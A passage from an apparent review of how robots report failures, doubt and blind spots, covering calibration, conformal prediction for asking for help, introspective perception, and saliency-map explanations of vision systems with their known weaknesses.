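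People judged speech to be much closer than the other three methods to how a person would explain the same failure, scoring it at least two points higher than each of them on a seven-point scale. On average, participants wanted robots to announce failures out loud. They found the robot's behaviour about equally unexpected with all four methods, except when the robot had hallucinated a block. In that case the method made a significant difference overall, although no two methods differed significantly.

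Ngo did not measure whether people understood what had gone wrong, and for the missing block the projection may have been more informative than speech. The projection put a red square where the robot had detected the block, while the spoken explanation, "My camera is not working", would leave a listener thinking that the robot could not see at all. People can prefer speech even when an image shows them better what the robot perceived.

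The best way for a robot to communicate also depends on the message. In *Help or Hindrance*, Tanjim, St. George and colleagues (2025) tested a robotic crash cart, the trolley that holds emergency supplies in a hospital. Working in small teams, 84 people treated a simulated patient using three versions of the cart, whose speech and lights were controlled by an operator. The first version spoke the number of the drawer they needed and flashed its lights when medication was due. The second used lights for the drawer and speech for the medication reminder, and the third gave no signals. People found the first version the most useful and the easiest to use, and they rated the second more useful than the third.

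The ratings are for two combinations of signals, so they do not show how much each signal contributed. The result still makes sense, because a spoken number tells someone which drawer to open while they are looking at the patient, whereas a reminder only has to get the attention of people who already know what to do.

Screens are a stronger alternative because they can show exactly which objects the robot has detected, and a screen improved people's commands in Perlmutter and colleagues' experiment. But some people cannot see a screen, and others need to keep their eyes on their work. Designers also have to decide in advance what a screen will show, whereas a user can ask a question about anything. These are reasons to give a robot both a screen and speech, although a user who gets everything they need from the screen does not need the robot to speak.

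Sometimes watching cannot provide the missing information, however long someone watches. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a robot arm that learns from demonstrations, such as a person guiding a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. The robot has to work out whether the distance doesn't matter or the person was too busy with the cup to control it. Merker and colleagues model the probability of a demonstration $\tau$ as

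$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Here $\phi_i(\tau)$ measures one feature of the movement, such as its distance from the laptop, $\theta_i$ is how much the person cares about that feature, and $\beta_i$ is how carefully they attended to it. Only the product of $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ affects the result, so if it is close to zero, the demonstrations fit equally well whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or wasn't paying attention to it.

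Their software therefore looks for relevant features that vary unusually widely between demonstrations. The robot then names the feature, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people who received this message gave more informative corrections than people who received no guidance or only watched the robot's behaviour. This is good evidence that words can improve people's corrections in a way that watching does not. Speech may not have been necessary, since a screen that highlighted the laptop might have worked too. The robot was also unsure about what the person wanted rather than what was on the table.

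### Reliability and the cost of talk

Someone who always gets the right jar has little reason to ask how the robot chose it. Engineers might therefore do more for users by improving the detector than by teaching the robot to discuss its mistakes. Some research on trust supports this objection. Khanna and colleagues cite an experiment in which people considered a faulty robot far less trustworthy, and justifying the fault helped only when its consequences were less serious. Webb and colleagues cite another in which a robot repeatedly broke people's trust, and none of its apologies, denials, promises or explanations fully restored it.

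Better detection would reduce the need for explanations but not remove it. Suppose a kitchen robot fetches 20 objects a day and identifies 99% of them correctly. It will still bring the wrong one about six times a month, and the user will not know in advance which six. Talking can also make a robot more reliable. Merker and colleagues' arm improved its model of the task because it told people what it was still uncertain about after their demonstrations. Detection and explanation compete for an engineer's time, but neither replaces the other.

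Talking also takes time and attention. In an early trial by Tanjim and colleagues, the crash cart said "Kindly open drawer 1". People often searched through the drawers while waiting for it to finish, so the researchers shortened the message to "Drawer 1" and put numbers on the drawers. Khanna and colleagues mention an earlier study of a fact-checking system, in which more detailed explanations improved people's understanding and performance but took more time and attention.

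One solution is for the robot to say less as people learn. Some of Khanna and colleagues' participants heard full explanations in the first round and brief ones after that. In the last round, seven of those 11 people solved the placing problem, compared with two of the 11 who had heard only brief explanations. With so few participants, the difference could be due to chance, but the approach is sensible. Another solution is for the robot to explain only when asked, so that it takes up people's time only when they want to know something. This is a reason to prefer answering questions to constant description, but it works only if the person realises there is something to ask about.

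### A vacuum cleaner and a care robot

Whether a robot needs these abilities depends on who has to act on the information, what else could provide it and what happens if nobody has it. The table gives four invented situations.

| Situation | What the person needs to know | What could tell them without a description or an answer |
|---|---|---|
| A robot vacuum cleaner is caught in a cable | That it has stopped, and where | A beep, after which they can see the cable |
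| The vacuum cleaner never crosses a dark rug | That its sensor registers the rug as a drop | Perhaps trial and error with different rugs |
| A care robot brings one of two similar medicine boxes | Which medicine it has picked up | The label, if they can read it |
| A care robot helps someone sit down | Whether it has detected the stool behind them | Very little while they face the other way |

The vacuum cleaner shows that the general claim is false. It works alone most of the time, and its owner can use it effectively for years without asking what it sees. When a cable stops it, the owner would gain almost nothing from an explanation, like the people who watched Baxter's gripper fail to close round a box.

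The rug is different because the owner can't see the cause. Many robot vacuums shine infrared light at the floor to avoid falling down stairs, and a dark rug may reflect so little of it that the robot detects a drop. Saying "I stopped because I detected a drop" could spare the owner a lot of confusion. This ability is useful, but the robot can do its job acceptably without it because the owner can vacuum the rug by hand.

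The care robot is a better example for proponents. *Natural Language Explanations in Human-Collaborative Systems* (2017) lists robotic eldercare in the home as an application in which robots should state what they are deciding and why. Whether the robot needs to describe the medicine depends on the patient. Someone with good sight can read the box and correct the robot without a conversation. But if the patient is blind, the box has no braille and nobody else can check it, the task requires the robot to say which label it has read.

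For the person sitting down, a mistake could cause an injury before anyone has time to ask about it. They cannot safely look behind them and may not be able to hold a screen. The robot could announce that it has detected the stool, and the person should be able to ask whether it is still there. A seat sensor that stopped the robot automatically might be safer still, so even here a designer would have to compare speech with the alternatives. The experiments and these examples support at most the claim that these abilities are necessary for some tasks. The people who need them most are those who depend on a robot's hidden conclusions and have no good way to check them.

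Few experiments have tested robots with such people. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) describes a system that lets an assistive robot explain why it cannot continue and suggest what to do. In its developers' tests, the system correctly explained every failure to locate an object and 79% of the errors in the robot's record of the scene. Its suggestions for recovering were right 78% of the time. A vision-language model without access to the robot's internal information did considerably worse. The developers had not yet tested whether users found the explanations helpful.

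## Reporting doubt, blind spots and mistakes

A robot that says "This is sugar" doesn't tell listeners whether its detector scored the jar 0.62 or 0.99. A person would probably hedge in the first case, so listeners may assume the robot has no serious doubt. The robot also leaves out what it could not see, such as a label on the far side of the jar, and what would change its conclusion. A better report would be "It looks like sugar, but it could be salt. I can't see the label from here. If it says salt, I'll put the jar back."

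To produce such a report, the robot must record the gaps in its knowledge. Marfil, Bustos and Bandera (2026), in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension*, quote J. Wyatt's definition that a system has self-understanding if it explicitly represents some of what it does not know. A scene graph with no field for a score does not meet this definition for the jar, because it has nowhere to record the robot's doubt about it.

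### Scores that match the success rate

A robot's confidence is calibrated if it matches how often its conclusions are right. Suppose a manufacturer checks 200 of the kitchen robot's conclusions. Of the 100 that scored 0.9, 75 were right, and of the 100 that scored 0.6, 60 were right. The robot is well calibrated at 0.6 but overconfident at 0.9. A common summary of such gaps is the expected calibration error, which groups conclusions by score and averages the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

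$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\big| = \frac{100}{200}\,|0.75 - 0.9| + \frac{100}{200}\,|0.6 - 0.6| = 0.075$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of conclusions in group $b$, $N$ is the total, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share that were right and $\text{conf}_b$ is their average score.

The manufacturer could fit a curve that converts raw scores into more accurate ones, so that 0.9 becomes about 0.75. The robot would still choose the same label but would report more doubt. A well-calibrated score can still be uninformative. A detector that scored every jar 0.7 and was right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its scores would not help anyone tell which labels were more likely to be wrong.

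A VLA may have no score for the jar. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) instead uses the average probability that a model gives to the movements it selects, and compares it with how often the robot completes simulated tasks. For OpenVLA, calibration improved until about halfway through a task, then levelled off or got worse. After knocking over a bottle, for example, a model can still give its next movement a high probability even though the task can no longer succeed. Averaging the confidence over 20 rewordings of the instruction cut OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40%. *CalVLA* (2026) retrains the model on the outcomes of its attempts so that its probabilities better separate successes from failures.

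The user would learn from such a figure how likely the robot is to complete its task, not how likely the jar is to contain sugar.

### A set of labels instead of one

Even with calibrated scores, a developer has to decide how much doubt should make the robot ask a question. Conformal prediction provides a rule for this by replacing the single label with a set of labels that contains the true one at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90%.

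The developer first collects calibration scenes with known labels, say 99 jars. For each jar, the software calculates one minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. This value is close to 0 if the classifier strongly favoured the truth and close to 1 if it almost ruled it out. The software sorts the values from smallest to largest and, for $N$ scenes and an error rate $\epsilon$, takes the one in position

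$$\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil = \lceil 100 \times 0.9 \rceil = 90$$

Suppose the 90th smallest value is 0.72. For any new jar, the set then includes every label that scores at least 1 − 0.72 = 0.28. For the jar on the left, the set contains only "sugar" (0.62) and "salt" (0.31), because the other labels share the remaining 0.07. Since the set has two labels, the robot asks, "Is this sugar or salt?"

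The 90% comes from a counting argument. If the new jar resembles the calibration jars, its value is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places, the value is at most 0.72, so the set contains the true label. The scores do not have to be calibrated for this to work, but worse scores generally lead to larger sets and more questions.

The argument fails if new scenes do not resemble the calibration scenes. A developer might calibrate the robot on printed packets in a bright showroom and then sell it to someone who keeps everything in glass jars in a dim kitchen. The sets could then miss the true label far more than 10% of the time, and the method would not warn the user.

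The 90% is also an average over all scenes, so the sets could be right for almost every bag of flour and wrong for most jars of salt. With only 99 calibration scenes, the rate a particular robot achieves would also vary by chance, typically staying within about three percentage points of 90%.

### Robots that ask for help

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to decide when a robot should ask a person for help. In one example, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a plastic bowl and a metal one are on the counter. The system, KnowNo, has a language model write four possible next steps and adds a fifth option for anything not listed. The model scores all five, and conformal prediction removes those with low scores. If more than one is left, the robot asks the person to choose.

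Ren and colleagues calibrated KnowNo on 400 examples and set a stricter threshold in case those examples were unrepresentative. They tested it on a mobile robot in an office kitchen with a target success rate of 85%. The robot chose a correct plan 87% of the time, compared with 62% when it never asked for help, but it asked in 67% of trials. It completed only 76% of the tasks because it could not always carry out the plan it chose, as the guarantee assumes it can. When the team tested the planning alone with GPT-3.5, which is biased towards some answer letters, the plans were still correct 87% of the time, but the share of trials that needed help rose to 86%.

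KnowNo would not have caught the mistake about the salt. It deals with ambiguous instructions, and its guarantee assumes that the language model's input text describes the objects correctly. If the detector had labeled the salt "jar of sugar" in that text, the robot would have had one obvious plan and no reason to ask for help.

Later work applies conformal prediction to what the robot sees. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (Sundarsingh, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the map of labelled objects that a robot builds as it moves. The planner keeps a set distance from each kind of object and completes its missions at a success rate the user specifies, even though some labels are uncertain. *CPNav* (2026) applies the method to a robot's choice of where to go next when searching for an object. It also notes that other researchers have used the method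 to turn an object detector's single label into a set of possible labels, as in the jar example.

Another extension covers cases in which the robot has no good option. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026), software predicts the result of several possible movements and describes each in a sentence. A vision-language model then scores these descriptions along with "none of the above". If one movement remains after conformal prediction, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks the person what they want. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to demonstrate the correct movement and learns from that. In ambiguous situations, this was a 30% improvement on methods that used the model's scores without calibration. Yuan and colleagues found that these uncalibrated scores could be overconfident.

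Ren and colleagues' guarantee also depends on the person giving a correct answer. Someone across the kitchen may be no better than the robot at telling salt from sugar, and may guess. The robot would do better to ask "Can you read me the label?" because the user can easily check the answer.

### Seeing no one and not being able to see

Missed objects and people are harder to report than uncertain labels because there may be no detection to attach a score to. Suppose a care robot has to check that a bedroom is empty before it moves a hoist. Before the robot looks, there is a 20% chance that someone is in the room. Its detector finds 95% of people in view and never reports one who isn't there. If the robot can see the whole floor and detects no one, the chance falls to about 1%. If the bed hides 40% of the places where a person could be, the chance falls only to about 10%. An execution log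 that stored only detections would look the same in both cases.

The robot therefore has to record which areas its sensors covered as well as what they found. Showing the camera's field of view would not be enough, because the bed can hide the floor behind it even when that floor is within the camera's angle. The table shows how the robot's answer should depend on its data.

| What the robot's data show | What the robot can say |
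|---|---|
| The area was in view, the image was good and the detector found nothing | "I saw no one by the window." |
| The area was in view, but the image was probably unreliable | "I can't rely on my camera near the window." |
| Something blocked the view, or the area was out of range | "I could not see behind the bed." |
| The detector has no category for the object | "I can't recognise walking frames, so there may be one here." |

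### Predicting when vision will fail

To give the second answer in the table, the robot needs a way to identify unreliable images. The detector's own score may not reveal them, because a network can give a high score to a wrong answer. Some researchers therefore train a second model to predict when the detector will fail.

In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) built a model to predict when the vision system of a small drone would fail as it flew among trees with a single forward-facing camera. The model used the raw image and the recent motion in the video to produce a failure score between 0 and 1. They trained it by comparing the drone's classifications of which flight paths were clear with those from a more reliable pair of cameras. The model predicted errors better than the vision system's own measure of uncertainty. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone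 moved sideways or up and down for three seconds to get a different view. It flew over 1,000 metres on average before a pilot had to step in.

The model flagged images with glare, images taken during fast turns, and images of open ground unlike anything in its training data. But it produced only a score, and the researchers identified these causes by looking at the images. A robot using the same model could report low confidence in a camera image but couldn't report that glare was the cause.

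*Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots* (Rabiee and Biswas, 2023) presents a general version in which robots collect their own training data by comparing sensors with one another or checking earlier estimates against later ones. On a university campus, a robot that used the predictions to discount unreliable parts of the image averaged 621 metres between failures to track its position, compared with 357 metres without them. On two simulated routes with fast turns, however, the robot discounted so much of the image that the software had too little to track and failed more often.

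They also predicted where a network that estimates distances would be wrong by more than a metre. The software colours the image green where it predicts a correct estimate, red where it predicts an error and blue where the scene is out of range. This is close to the distinction a robot needs to report its blind spots. The predictor's recall, normally the share of errors that a method catches, was 0.87. But a rival method that flagged almost no errors still scored 0.50, so the figures seem to be averages of the scores for correct and incorrect estimates. If so, the reported precision of 0.63 suggests that most of the warnings were false alarms, and users would soon tire of a robot that gave so many.

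Rabiee and Biswas also found that the predicted errors of another distance estimator fell mainly into two groups, one with reflections and glare and one with dark strips at the bottom of walls. If an engineer named such groups, the robot could give a likely reason for its doubt. This would be harder with the salt, because the training data come from a better sensor or a later view, and neither would show what is in the jar. The robot might have to learn from the user's corrections instead.

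Recent systems for VLAs mostly predict whether the task will fail. *RoboMonitor* (2026) uses the robot's camera views to track the task's stage and detect failure or completion. In examples from *ReAP* (2026), such as a cloth slipping from a gripper, a predictor gives a warning before a separate failure detector does. *VLAConf* (Huang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) estimates confidence by comparing a VLA's hidden states with those from successful demonstrations at the same stage. The stage matters because an open gripper is normal before a grasp but a bad sign after the robot has lifted something. The method then uses a small set of successes and failures to convert this similarity into a probability of success. In simulation, handing control to an expert when the probability was low increased the success rate.

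Similarity to successful demonstrations is a reasonable way to detect dropped cloths and missed grasps, but it could fail to reveal that the robot has picked up salt instead of sugar. A jar of salt looks much like the sugar jars in the demonstrations, and the robot would grasp it in the usual way, so the estimated probability of success could stay high and the mistake could go unnoticed until someone tasted the coffee.

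### Comparing the robot's scene with the user's

Sometimes the user is the first to notice a mistake. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics*, the 2026 study of an assistive robot, deals with this situation. The robot is an arm on a wheelchair for people with severe motor impairments. When a user asks why it can't do something, a language model looks for the point at which the robot's model of the scene differs from what the question implies. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* distinguishes several answers:

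- The robot has no general knowledge of the object. It has never learned what a pineapple is.
- It knows the object but has not located one in the current scene, such as a purple mug.
- It has not learned the action, such as cutting an apple.
- It has learned the action, but a condition is missing. It can't pour from a flask until its records show that it is holding one.
- Nothing is wrong, and the robot can do what the user asked about.

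The first two answers call for different responses. Moving the wheelchair might bring a purple mug into view, but it won't help the robot recognize a pineapple, because the robot has no category for pineapples.

The system scored 79% on errors about an object's state, such as whether a microwave is open, and many of its mistakes came from odd names in the robot's records. One cabinet was stored under its product name, "ikea_bagganas", which the language model sometimes took for a bag. With a dictionary of such names, accuracy rose to about 92%.

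Both the 79% for states and the 100% for failures to locate an object come from small samples of 11 and 13 test cases, each run three times. One of the researchers and the language model that had written the answers graded them, though their grades agreed closely. To score 100%, the robot only had to state correctly whether an object was in its model of the scene, not explain why an object was missing.

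If the user then insists that the mug is there, a vision-language model checks the camera image and may suggest moving the wheelchair for a better view. If that fails, the user can guide the arm to the mug, and the software adds it to the scene. If the user says, "But the microwave is open!", the software changes its record to match. This fixes mistakes quickly, but a user who misremembers could introduce a new one. It would be safer for the robot to record who supplied the information and check it when the microwave next comes into view.

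### How people interpret stated confidence

A well-calibrated confidence figure is useful only if people understand it. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026), the largest study here, concerns chatbots. In its eight interviews, people interpreted a confidence percentage in quite different ways. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, some as the share of the answer that was accurate, and others as how closely the answer followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer, so they didn't need to, which would be the most dangerous reading in the jar example.

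In an experiment with 5,151 people, showing a chatbot's confidence or sources had a small effect on what people thought of it. The effect disappeared once they learned whether the answer was correct. If people respond to robots in the same way, a household whose robot has twice brought salt by mistake may pay little attention to the next confidence percentage it gives.

Expressing doubt in words also has drawbacks. According to a research summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedged wording made people less likely to accept an AI system's answers without making their own decisions more accurate. It apparently made them more doubtful of right and wrong answers alike. *Explain Yourself* (2018), about a system that explains the behaviour of remote autonomous vehicles, reports informal feedback that phrases such as "it is likely" may reduce confidence in the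 system and may not suit high-risk work. Lower confidence isn't necessarily bad, though, because people should have less confidence in a robot that is often wrong.

The evidence from robots is limited. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), people lost trust in a robot that said, "I think I know the best way of doing the task." The researchers suspected that the words "I think" were the cause and tested a version without them in a study with 52 users, but trust was about the same. Several participants said that the robot was wrong about the best way, a problem that rewording could not fix.

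A robot could also show doubt by hesitating. *Anatomy of Uncertainty* (2026) points out that a robot may be unsure what an object is but still able to pick it up. A user couldn't tell from a pause whether the robot was having trouble identifying what was in a jar or picking the jar up, so it would be clearer for the robot to say "I'm not sure if this is salt."

People seem to find it useful to know what kind of mistake to expect. In *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates*, Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues (2026) showed 112 online participants real test results for robots doing household tasks. Participants trusted a robot more when its success rate was higher. They also valued descriptions of likely failures, such as picking up the wrong object instead of a bottle of green tea, and wanted both past results and the robot's own estimate for a new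 task. The "estimates" they saw were actually past results, so the study does not show how people would react to an overconfident robot. The kitchen robot could describe a likely failure by saying "I sometimes mistake salt for sugar", and its manufacturer could test it on jars of both and report how often this happens.

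## Explaining why the vision system reached its conclusion

A kitchen robot that says "I sometimes mistake salt for sugar" warns the user about its mistakes but doesn't explain any of them. The user may still want to know why it labelled a particular jar of salt "sugar". The explanation depends on how the robot's neural network produced that label, and image recognition researchers have been trying for about a decade to explain how such networks reach their conclusions.

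*Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) sets out what a good answer contains, using a photo of a western grebe, a water bird, as an example. A description mentions only what is in the photo, such as "a large bird with a white neck and black back in the water", which would also fit a Laysan albatross. A definition lists features typical of the species, whether or not the photo shows them. An explanation mentions features that are both visible and typical, such as the grebe's red eye.

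Suppose a robot identifies the contents of a jar as sugar. "White grains behind glass" describes what it sees, and "sugar is a sweet substance made of crystals" defines sugar, but neither explains why the robot chose sugar rather than salt. "I took it for sugar because the grains are coarse" could explain the choice, if the grains are coarse and salt usually looks finer. Pointing out that the grains are white would not explain it, since salt is white too.

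Hendricks and colleagues trained a network to write sentences explaining how a classifier had identified birds in photos. The network received each photo and the species the classifier had chosen, and training rewarded sentences that matched people's descriptions and made the species identifiable. A program given only the sentences could name the species from 59% of them, compared with 22% for plain descriptions, though the network had been trained to improve this score. Two experienced bird watchers ranked sentences from five versions of the system for 91 photos. The full version did best by a narrow margin, with an average rank of 2.78 against 2.92 to 3.22 for the others.

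The weakness of this method is that it works backwards from the label. When the researchers supplied a photo of a cliff swallow with the label "painted bunting", a brightly coloured bird, the method produced a sentence that included colours not in the photo. Hendricks and colleagues distinguish "introspection", which explains how a model determined its output, from "justification", which explains how the visible evidence fits the output. They chose justification as more useful to non-experts. But a justification can be a plausible account that does not reflect how the model reached its conclusion. A robot might cite coarse grains when its classifier had responded to the lid of the jar, and someone would have to examine the classifier to discover this.

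### How CoBot recognised its floor

CoBot, the office robot that narrated its trips, is a rare case in which researchers got a robot to give a spoken reason for its own classifier's conclusion about an image. When CoBot left an elevator, it relied on people nearby to tell it which floor it was on. Selvaraj trained a network to identify the floor from a photo taken just outside the elevator.

Selvaraj had five photos of each of six floors, three for training and two for checking. A network trained on so few photos can easily memorise them instead of learning what distinguishes the floors. Selvaraj therefore took the first seven of the network's nine layers from a network that could already recognise kinds of places, and trained only the last two from scratch. Training also compared photos in pairs, making the network's internal values more alike for photos of the same floor and less alike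 for photos of different floors. The network then identified the floor correctly in all 30 new photos that CoBot took on its trips. These came from a similar time of day and setting, so the result is little evidence of how well the network would do in a crowd or after dark.

To find out what the network had relied on, Selvaraj computed importance maps (often called saliency or attribution maps), which are image overlays marking the pixels that most influenced a vision model's output. The thesis compares three ways of making them.

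Occlusion covers a small square of the photo with a grey patch, runs the classifier, moves the patch and repeats. If confidence drops when the patch covers a door, the door mattered. With $J$ patched photos, the importance of pixel $i$ is

$$H_i = 1 - \frac{1}{J}\sum_{j=1}^{J} p_j\,C_{j,i}$$

where $p_j$ is the confidence in the original floor for photo $j$, and $C_{j,i}$ is 1 if the patch covers the pixel and 0 otherwise. (The thesis sets the marker to 1 for visible pixels, which would give the most important ones the lowest values, so this is probably a slip.)

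The gradient method calculates $|\partial p/\partial I_i|$, how much the confidence $p$ would change if a pixel's value $I_i$ changed very slightly, and keeps the largest value across the colour channels. The third method, contrastive marginal winning probability (C-MWP), works back from the output and assigns credit to the neurons that contributed to it. It then subtracts the credit for "not this floor", leaving the credit specific to this floor.

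The three maps did not agree. Other researchers had often judged maps by asking people which looked best, but Selvaraj used the classifier itself. The test blurs the whole photo, restores only the most important pixels and measures how much of the lost confidence returns:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{blurred}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{blurred}}}$$

If confidence is 0.9 for the original photo, 0.1 for the blurred one and 0.66 after the important quarter of the pixels is restored, the gain is (0.66 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.7. On the floor photos, restoring a quarter of the pixels gave an average gain of 0.71 for C-MWP, compared with at best 0.61 for gradients and 0.43 for occlusion.

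These figures depend heavily on what fills the rest of the photo. When Selvaraj used black instead of blur, C-MWP's gain fell to 0.39, perhaps because a mostly black photo resembles nothing the network was trained on. The averages also leave out photos in which restoring the "important" pixels lowered confidence, which are the strongest evidence against a map.

Selvaraj then kept only the pixels that both maps in a pair marked. In one photo, this left a glass door and the hallway behind it. That makes sense, because other floors had similar walls, carpets and hallways but no glass door. A second score, which rewards small regions that suffice for a correct answer, rose from 2.37 for the best single map to 3.30 for the best pair.

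### From important pixels to a sentence

A map can mark a door without naming it, so Selvaraj also ran an object detector, YOLO9000, on each photo. The program noted which square of a three-by-three grid each object was in, and kept only objects with at least half of their box in the important region. It then listed the objects kept from each floor's training photos. For a new photo, it filled a template with the objects that were also on the floor's list. For example, CoBot explained its conclusion that it was on floor 6 by saying that it saw a "pot at right bottom and sofa at right bottom".

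Such a sentence can be wrong even if the map is right. None of the lists includes a door. If a glass door distinguishes a floor but the detector has named only chairs and pots, the sentence will still be about chairs and pots. The sentences also relied on the gradient map alone, not on the overlap that had isolated the door. A listener would conclude that CoBot recognises floor 3 by its furniture, and might expect it to get lost if someone moved the chairs. Selvaraj could have tested this by painting out the chairs and running the classifier again, but the thesis reports no such test.

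Some of the reasons also fail Hendricks and colleagues' standard. The only entry for floor 4 is "furnishing" in the centre, which is also on the list for floor 5. The only entry for floor 7 is a pot, and floor 6 has a pot in the same square. Selvaraj required the lists to differ as a whole, but a sentence about one shared object is true of both floors, so it can't explain why the program chose one over the other. The wording also introduced an error in the description of a photo of floor 5, where the program found chairs in two different squares but placed both at "right bottom".

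The detector found nothing it could name in two photos of floor 7, so CoBot gave no explanation. This is arguably better than making one up, as a language model might have done.

### Grad-CAM and maps for object detectors

Plain gradients have a known flaw. Once a classifier is very confident, a slight change to even a crucial pixel may make no difference, so the pixel looks unimportant. Integrated gradients deal with this by adding up gradients along a path from a blank baseline image $b$ to the real image $x$. The importance of pixel $i$ is

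$$H_i = (x_i - b_i)\int_0^1 G_i\big(b + t\,(x - b)\big)\,dt$$

Here $G_i$ is the gradient of the label's score with respect to that pixel, and $t$ runs from 0 (the blank image) to 1 (the real one). Guided backpropagation instead discards negative values as it works back through the network, which gives sharper pictures.

The best-known method is Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju and the author of the CoBot thesis are different people). It uses the last layer in which the network still keeps track of position, often a grid of 14 by 14 cells. For each feature $k$, this layer holds a map $A^k$ of where the feature occurs. Grad-CAM first calculates how strongly each feature affects the score $y^c$ for label $c$, averaged over the $Z$ cells, and then adds up the feature maps with those weights:

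$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

ReLU sets negative values to zero, leaving only evidence for the label. The map is coarse, but it takes only one forward pass through the network and a partial backward pass, whereas occlusion takes a new forward pass for every position of the patch.

A Grad-CAM map for "sugar" would probably cover the grains in the jar, and so might a map for "salt", but the user wants to know why the robot chose one over the other. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) distinguishes "Why Husky?" from "Why Husky and not Shih-tzu?" and finds that the usual measures of map quality mostly test answers to the first question and neglect the second. An engineer could compute a map for the difference between the sugar and salt scores, which would mark the parts of the image that favoured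 sugar over salt.

Robots mostly use object detectors, which produce boxes as well as labels. Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps*, explain a detection without access to the detector's insides. Their method, D-RISE, makes about 5,000 copies of the image, each with a random half or so hidden, and runs the detector on all of them. In each copy it looks for the detection $d_j$ most similar to the original one $d_t$, using

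$$s(d_t, d_j) = \text{IoU}(L_t, L_j)\cdot\frac{P_t \cdot P_j}{\|P_t\|\,\|P_j\|}\cdot O_j$$

The similarity between two detections is the product of the overlap of their boxes, the similarity of their label scores and the detector's confidence that the box contains any object. If these are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.5, the similarity is 0.36. The final map is the sum of the random masks, weighted by these similarities. Pixels score highly if the detector still tended to find the object when those pixels were visible.

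D-RISE's maps showed that detectors often use things outside an object's bounding box. For example, a tap helped a detector find a sink, and ski poles helped it find skis. D-RISE can also produce a map for an object that the detector missed, which would help answer a question like "Why didn't you see the jar on the right?" But producing a map took 70 seconds per image with one common detector and 170 with another, on a powerful graphics processor. Newer hardware would be faster, but a robot's onboard computer may be no faster than that processor.

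*DExT* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2022) makes separate maps for the label and for each edge of the box. In one example, a detector labelled a dog as a cat. The maps marked the striped background along the edge of the dog's body and a shape that the researchers interpreted as a long tail, common in the cats the detector was trained on. This diagnosis is plausible, but another viewer might have blamed the stripes.

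### Maps that barely change when the network does

A map can neatly cover the bird in a photo without explaining why the network chose the label "bird", as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights, the numbers it had learned, with random ones, working layer by layer from the output down and recomputing the map after each step. Since the network was losing everything it had learned, a map that explained its conclusions should have changed beyond recognition.

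Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed. Those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines guided backpropagation with Grad-CAM, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, the positive and negative values became scrambled, but the outline of the bird was still visible after several steps. That method multiplies gradients by the image, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network does. Adebayo and colleagues also found that some maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without a trained network.

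"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also tested networks trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise the answers. Guided backpropagation still marked parts of the image that looked like sensible reasons.

The same problem affects object detectors. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applied the random-weights check to a smoothed version of guided backpropagation, and the maps this method produced for the box edges of the Faster R-CNN detector failed. Padmanabhan and colleagues had found that the same method did best in both their user study and their numerical measures. People may therefore prefer a method whose maps can look much the same whether or not the detector has learned anything.

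D-RISE passed the random-weights check, as did the maps of a newer network in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). Passing shows that a map depends on what the network learned. User studies are needed to test whether people can do anything useful with the map.

### Whether maps help people spot mistakes

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 non-experts to judge whether a classifier had labelled photos correctly, much as a user has to decide whether the jar really contains sugar. Each person saw the photos with the classifier's label and confidence score, and some also saw an importance map or three similar photos from the classifier's training data. About a third of the photos had been altered to fool the classifier. The table shows how often participants judged correctly.

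| Shown with the label and score | Everyday objects and animals | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM map | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Map of the pixels that best preserve the score | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the most eye-catching object, made without the classifier | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar training photos | 76.1% | 57.2% |

Nguyen and colleagues found that Grad-CAM maps made almost no difference and did no better than a map unrelated to the classifier. Showing people similar photos helped more with everyday images but did harm with dog breeds, which most people can't tell apart. On unaltered dog photos, a rule that accepted every label with a score of at least 0.5 was right 81% of the time, more often than people who saw the scores, with or without maps. Common automatic measures, such as whether the brightest point of a map falls on the object, poorly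 predicted how much the map helped.

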